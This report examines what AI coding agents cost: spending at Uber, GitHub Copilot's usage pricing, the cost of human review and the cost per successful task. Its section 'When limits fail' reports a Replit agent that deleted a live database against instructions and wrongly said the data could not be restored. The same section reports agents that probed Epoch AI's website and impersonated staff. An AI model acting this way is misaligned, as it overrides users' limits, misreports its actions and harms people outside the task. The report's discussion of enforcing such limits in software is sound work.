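The ride-hailing company Uber reported in August 2026 that it had quadrupled the number of employees who use the most advanced AI tools. With four times as many users and no other changes, the price of a token would have to fall by 75% to keep the bill from rising. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

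Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The figure comes from logs, but without an earlier average for comparison, it doesn't show how fast use per person is growing.

The longest Claude Code turns have become longer, though the typical turn has not, and the longest turns matter most for cost. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the top 1% cost at least $178 each, so they accounted for at least 18% of all spending. Doubling the length of a run more than doubles its cost.

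One manager complained in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that many developers default to the most expensive model for a very small gain in quality. The manager's company was working on blocking those models. The founder of another company, which has about 700 employees, hadn't had much of a problem with this. These are anecdotes, but 17 of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues used commercial models, and many had picked the most capable ones available.

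Some employers encouraged wasteful spending on AI. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and that both Amazon and Meta have since dropped such rankings. Nobody seems to have measured what share of spending is wasted.

Market-wide figures combine the effects of all these causes. He et al. report that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026, a 68-fold increase in 15 months. Part of that increase must come from customers who moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the world's hardware capacity for running agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year.

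### Companies that spent more than they planned

Uber, the best-documented case, encouraged employees to use AI coding tools as much as possible and ranked teams by their usage. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had used up its 2026 budget for these tools in four months. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was still hard to connect the increased use with more useful features for customers.

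Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). The limits are separate, so an employee with two tools could spend $3,000 a month.

In August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, announced that the company's cost per token had fallen. He credited better prompt caching, a different default model, efficiency tests of new models, and showing engineers their hourly spending. He also wrote that the improvement didn't come from restricting access, although Uber had already capped each employee's spending. Rogelberg notes that Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before.

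The total bill can rise even when the cost per token falls, because long runs re-read more cached text, which is cheap per token but increases the total. In the refund example, a 20-step run costs $0.39 for 420,000 input tokens, or 93 cents per million. An 80-step run costs $3.96 for 6.48 million tokens, or 61 cents per million. The longer run costs ten times as much in total, although it is a third cheaper by Uber's measure.

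Other reports are harder to check. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) reports a claim by Databricks, a data company, that customers had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars in one month. Databricks was launching a product to prevent this, so it has an interest in the claim. Landymore repeats reports that, in a single month, one employee used more than $150,000 of tokens and an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude. The $500 million figure is so extreme that it needs better evidence than a report about an unnamed company.

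Ordinary spending seems to be much lower. El-Ramly cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Code of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150–250 a month. *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer*, a page by the software vendor Jellyfish, cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of technology leaders spent $200–500 per developer per month and about 6% spent more than $2,000. Landymore cites research by the payments company Ramp showing that the heaviest-spending businesses spend around $7,500 per employee per month. These figures can all be true because a few users and companies spend far more than the rest.

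Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. For a developer paid $120,000 a year, that would be over $10,000 a month, at least 20 times the $200–500 that many companies spend now. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and its forecast depends on use continuing to grow faster than prices fall.

### From flat fees to paying for use

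Under a flat fee, the customer knows the price in advance and the provider bears the uncertainty about costs. This worked while AI coding tools mainly completed lines of code. When GitHub (2026) announced new pricing for its Copilot assistant, it explained that a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub had been paying much of the extra cost of running long sessions and called the old pricing "no longer sustainable".

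Since June 1, 2026, Copilot customers have paid for the tokens they use, including cached ones. Monthly prices stayed the same, but each plan now includes credits equal to its price, so the $10 individual plan comes with $10 of credits. At the costs Zhu and colleagues recorded, $10 would cover 16 sessions of median cost but only one of average cost. A session at the 99th percentile of cost would use more than four months of credits from the $39 plan.

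The new system gives organisations more control. They can set budgets for the whole company or a department, and GitHub added budgets for individual users when the change took effect. Organisations can also share unused credits among employees. When the credits run out, they can pay for more or stop. Previously, a user who reached the limit could continue with a cheaper model, but GitHub removed that option.

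GitHub also had to limit use before the change, by temporarily tightening its individual plans and pausing some purchases of its business plan. Neowin's *It's official* reports that new customers couldn't sign up for several individual plans either. According to Jellyfish, the coding tool Cursor had already moved to credits in 2025, and its competitor Windsurf changed its plans in March 2026.

### The people who check the work

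Reviewing an agent's work can easily cost more than producing it. The payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 code changes written by agents each week after human review, according to Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would cost $15 per change and about $1 million a year. The average coding session in the data from Zhu and colleagues cost $9.70. (Stripe hasn't published its review times, so the 15 minutes is only an illustration.)

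Cheaper tokens do nothing to reduce this cost. Suppose a clerk checks every refund the agent proposes and redoes the ones that are wrong. The agent saves money only if

m + r + f × h < h

Here m is the cost of the model, r the cost of the review, f the share of refunds that the agent gets wrong, and h the cost of a refund that the clerk handles alone. With m at $0.39, f at 18% and h at $1, the agent saves money only if the review costs less than 43 cents, or 52 seconds of the clerk's time. If the model became 13 times cheaper, the limit would rise to 95 seconds, so a two-minute review would still cost too much. Fewer errors would help a little, but the shop would gain most by checking only some refunds or making each check quicker.

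Researchers have begun to count human oversight as part of an agent's cost. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) argues that the cost of oversight and of connecting agents to existing systems can decide whether an agent is worth having. It cites industry figures in which only 25% of AI projects delivered the expected return. In its model, a single rule for when the agent must ask a person determines both the system's reliability and its oversight cost.

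#### Comparisons with human work

Good comparisons of the total cost per finished task are scarce. Some developers told Pan and colleagues that their agents finish work ten times faster than people, even when the agents take minutes, but this is a self-reported comparison of time, not cost. In the survey, only 39% of developers had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed.

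Measuring how much agents help has been difficult in controlled studies too. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a recent METR study whose raw results suggested that newer agents speed up developers. METR couldn't give a firm figure because of who took part and how unreliable the time measurements were. Selection is a serious problem for such studies, since developers who benefit most from agents may refuse to take part if they might have to work without them.

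*Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a particle physics paper, gives a rare account of the tokens that agents used over a whole project, based on complete session logs from about two months. At list prices, the agents would have cost about as much as the computing time for the numerical checks, which the paper puts at $6,000–20,000. The researchers had a subscription, so this isn't what they paid. One project also can't show what the same work would have cost without agents.

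Comparing computing costs with salaries can be misleading. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026), a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia says that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. But his team works on deep learning, so the computing may include training models as well as running agents. The comparison also doesn't show how much work each dollar bought.

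The quality of the work matters as much as its cost. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. An agent could still save money on such tasks if correcting its work takes less time than doing the task from scratch.

### When limits fail

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent made by Replit, which sells tools for building software, had deleted his live database after he told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but he was able to restore it.

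The freeze failed because it was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still change the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures enforce limits in software instead of relying on the agent to follow instructions. The evidence is a user's account, which the company largely confirmed.

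An agent can also affect people who never chose to use it. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. The agents were taking part in a safety evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. They didn't reach any private data. A test environment with no connection to outside websites would have prevented these events, but it would also have ruled out tests that need the live web.

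The third failure involved only money. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, caught his agent wasting $1,000 of tokens over a weekend, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*. This is an anecdote about a sum that is small for a company, but it shows why it matters whether a spending cap is daily or monthly. A daily limit of $100 would have stopped the agent at $200 over the two days, while a monthly limit of $1,500, like Uber's, would not have stopped it.

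Databricks uses both kinds of limit for its own engineers. Agrawal, Cao and colleagues explain in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend* that all the company's coding agents send their requests through one system, which enforces separate daily and monthly budgets. Engineers can raise their own budgets without waiting for approval. The budgets therefore stop an unattended agent but hardly slow down an engineer who wants to continue. They won't stop an engineer who keeps raising them out of habit.

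### What public data can't show

The most useful figure for judging an agent would be

cost per successful task = (model use + review + repairs) / number of tasks that succeed

Public sources contain only pieces of it:

| Source | Spending | Tasks attempted | Tasks that succeeded | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions recorded by Zhu and colleagues | Yes, at list prices | Yes | No | No |
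| Stripe's figure in Hsu and colleagues | No | No | Changes merged per week | No |
| Uber's statements in Rogelberg | Only that cost per token fell | No | No | No |

Combining the figures doesn't help, because they describe different companies and different work. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of all messages and tool results from their public data to protect users' privacy, so outsiders can't judge whether a session achieved its purpose. Stripe's figure leaves out the changes that reviewers rejected, which also cost money.

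The least understood question is how the cost per successful task changes as a company uses agents more. The cost could fall, because the company spreads the work of writing instructions and tests over more tasks. It could also rise, because companies tend to automate the easy tasks first.

Suppose the shop at first gives its agent only simple refunds, which take 10 steps and cost $0.145 each. If the agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, 90% of these refunds succeed, so each successful one costs 16 cents. The shop then adds an equal number of difficult refunds, which take 30 steps and succeed 74% of the time. The average cost per successful refund rises to 54 cents, although the agent's error rate per step hasn't changed. If the shop published only its totals, a reader couldn't tell whether the agent had got worse or the work had got harder.

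Better records would need to describe an agent's work as well as its cost. Hsu and colleagues point out that financial companies have no shared way to state what an agent may do, how independently, and under what controls. Their working draft proposes a standard profile for each agent that would become invalid after a major change to the model, tools or permissions. It also proposes testing whether the controls work in practice. For example, a claim that people approve the agent's actions would fail if the logs showed that they approved everything by reflex.

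The proposed profile covers reliability but not cost. *READY or Not* (2026) covers both. It runs an agent on representative cases, estimates the reliability and cost of different rules for human review, and picks the cheapest rule that meets a chosen reliability target. It then tests that rule on cases it has not used before. A company that repeated this as its workload grew, and published the results, could show how the cost of a successful task changes with scale.
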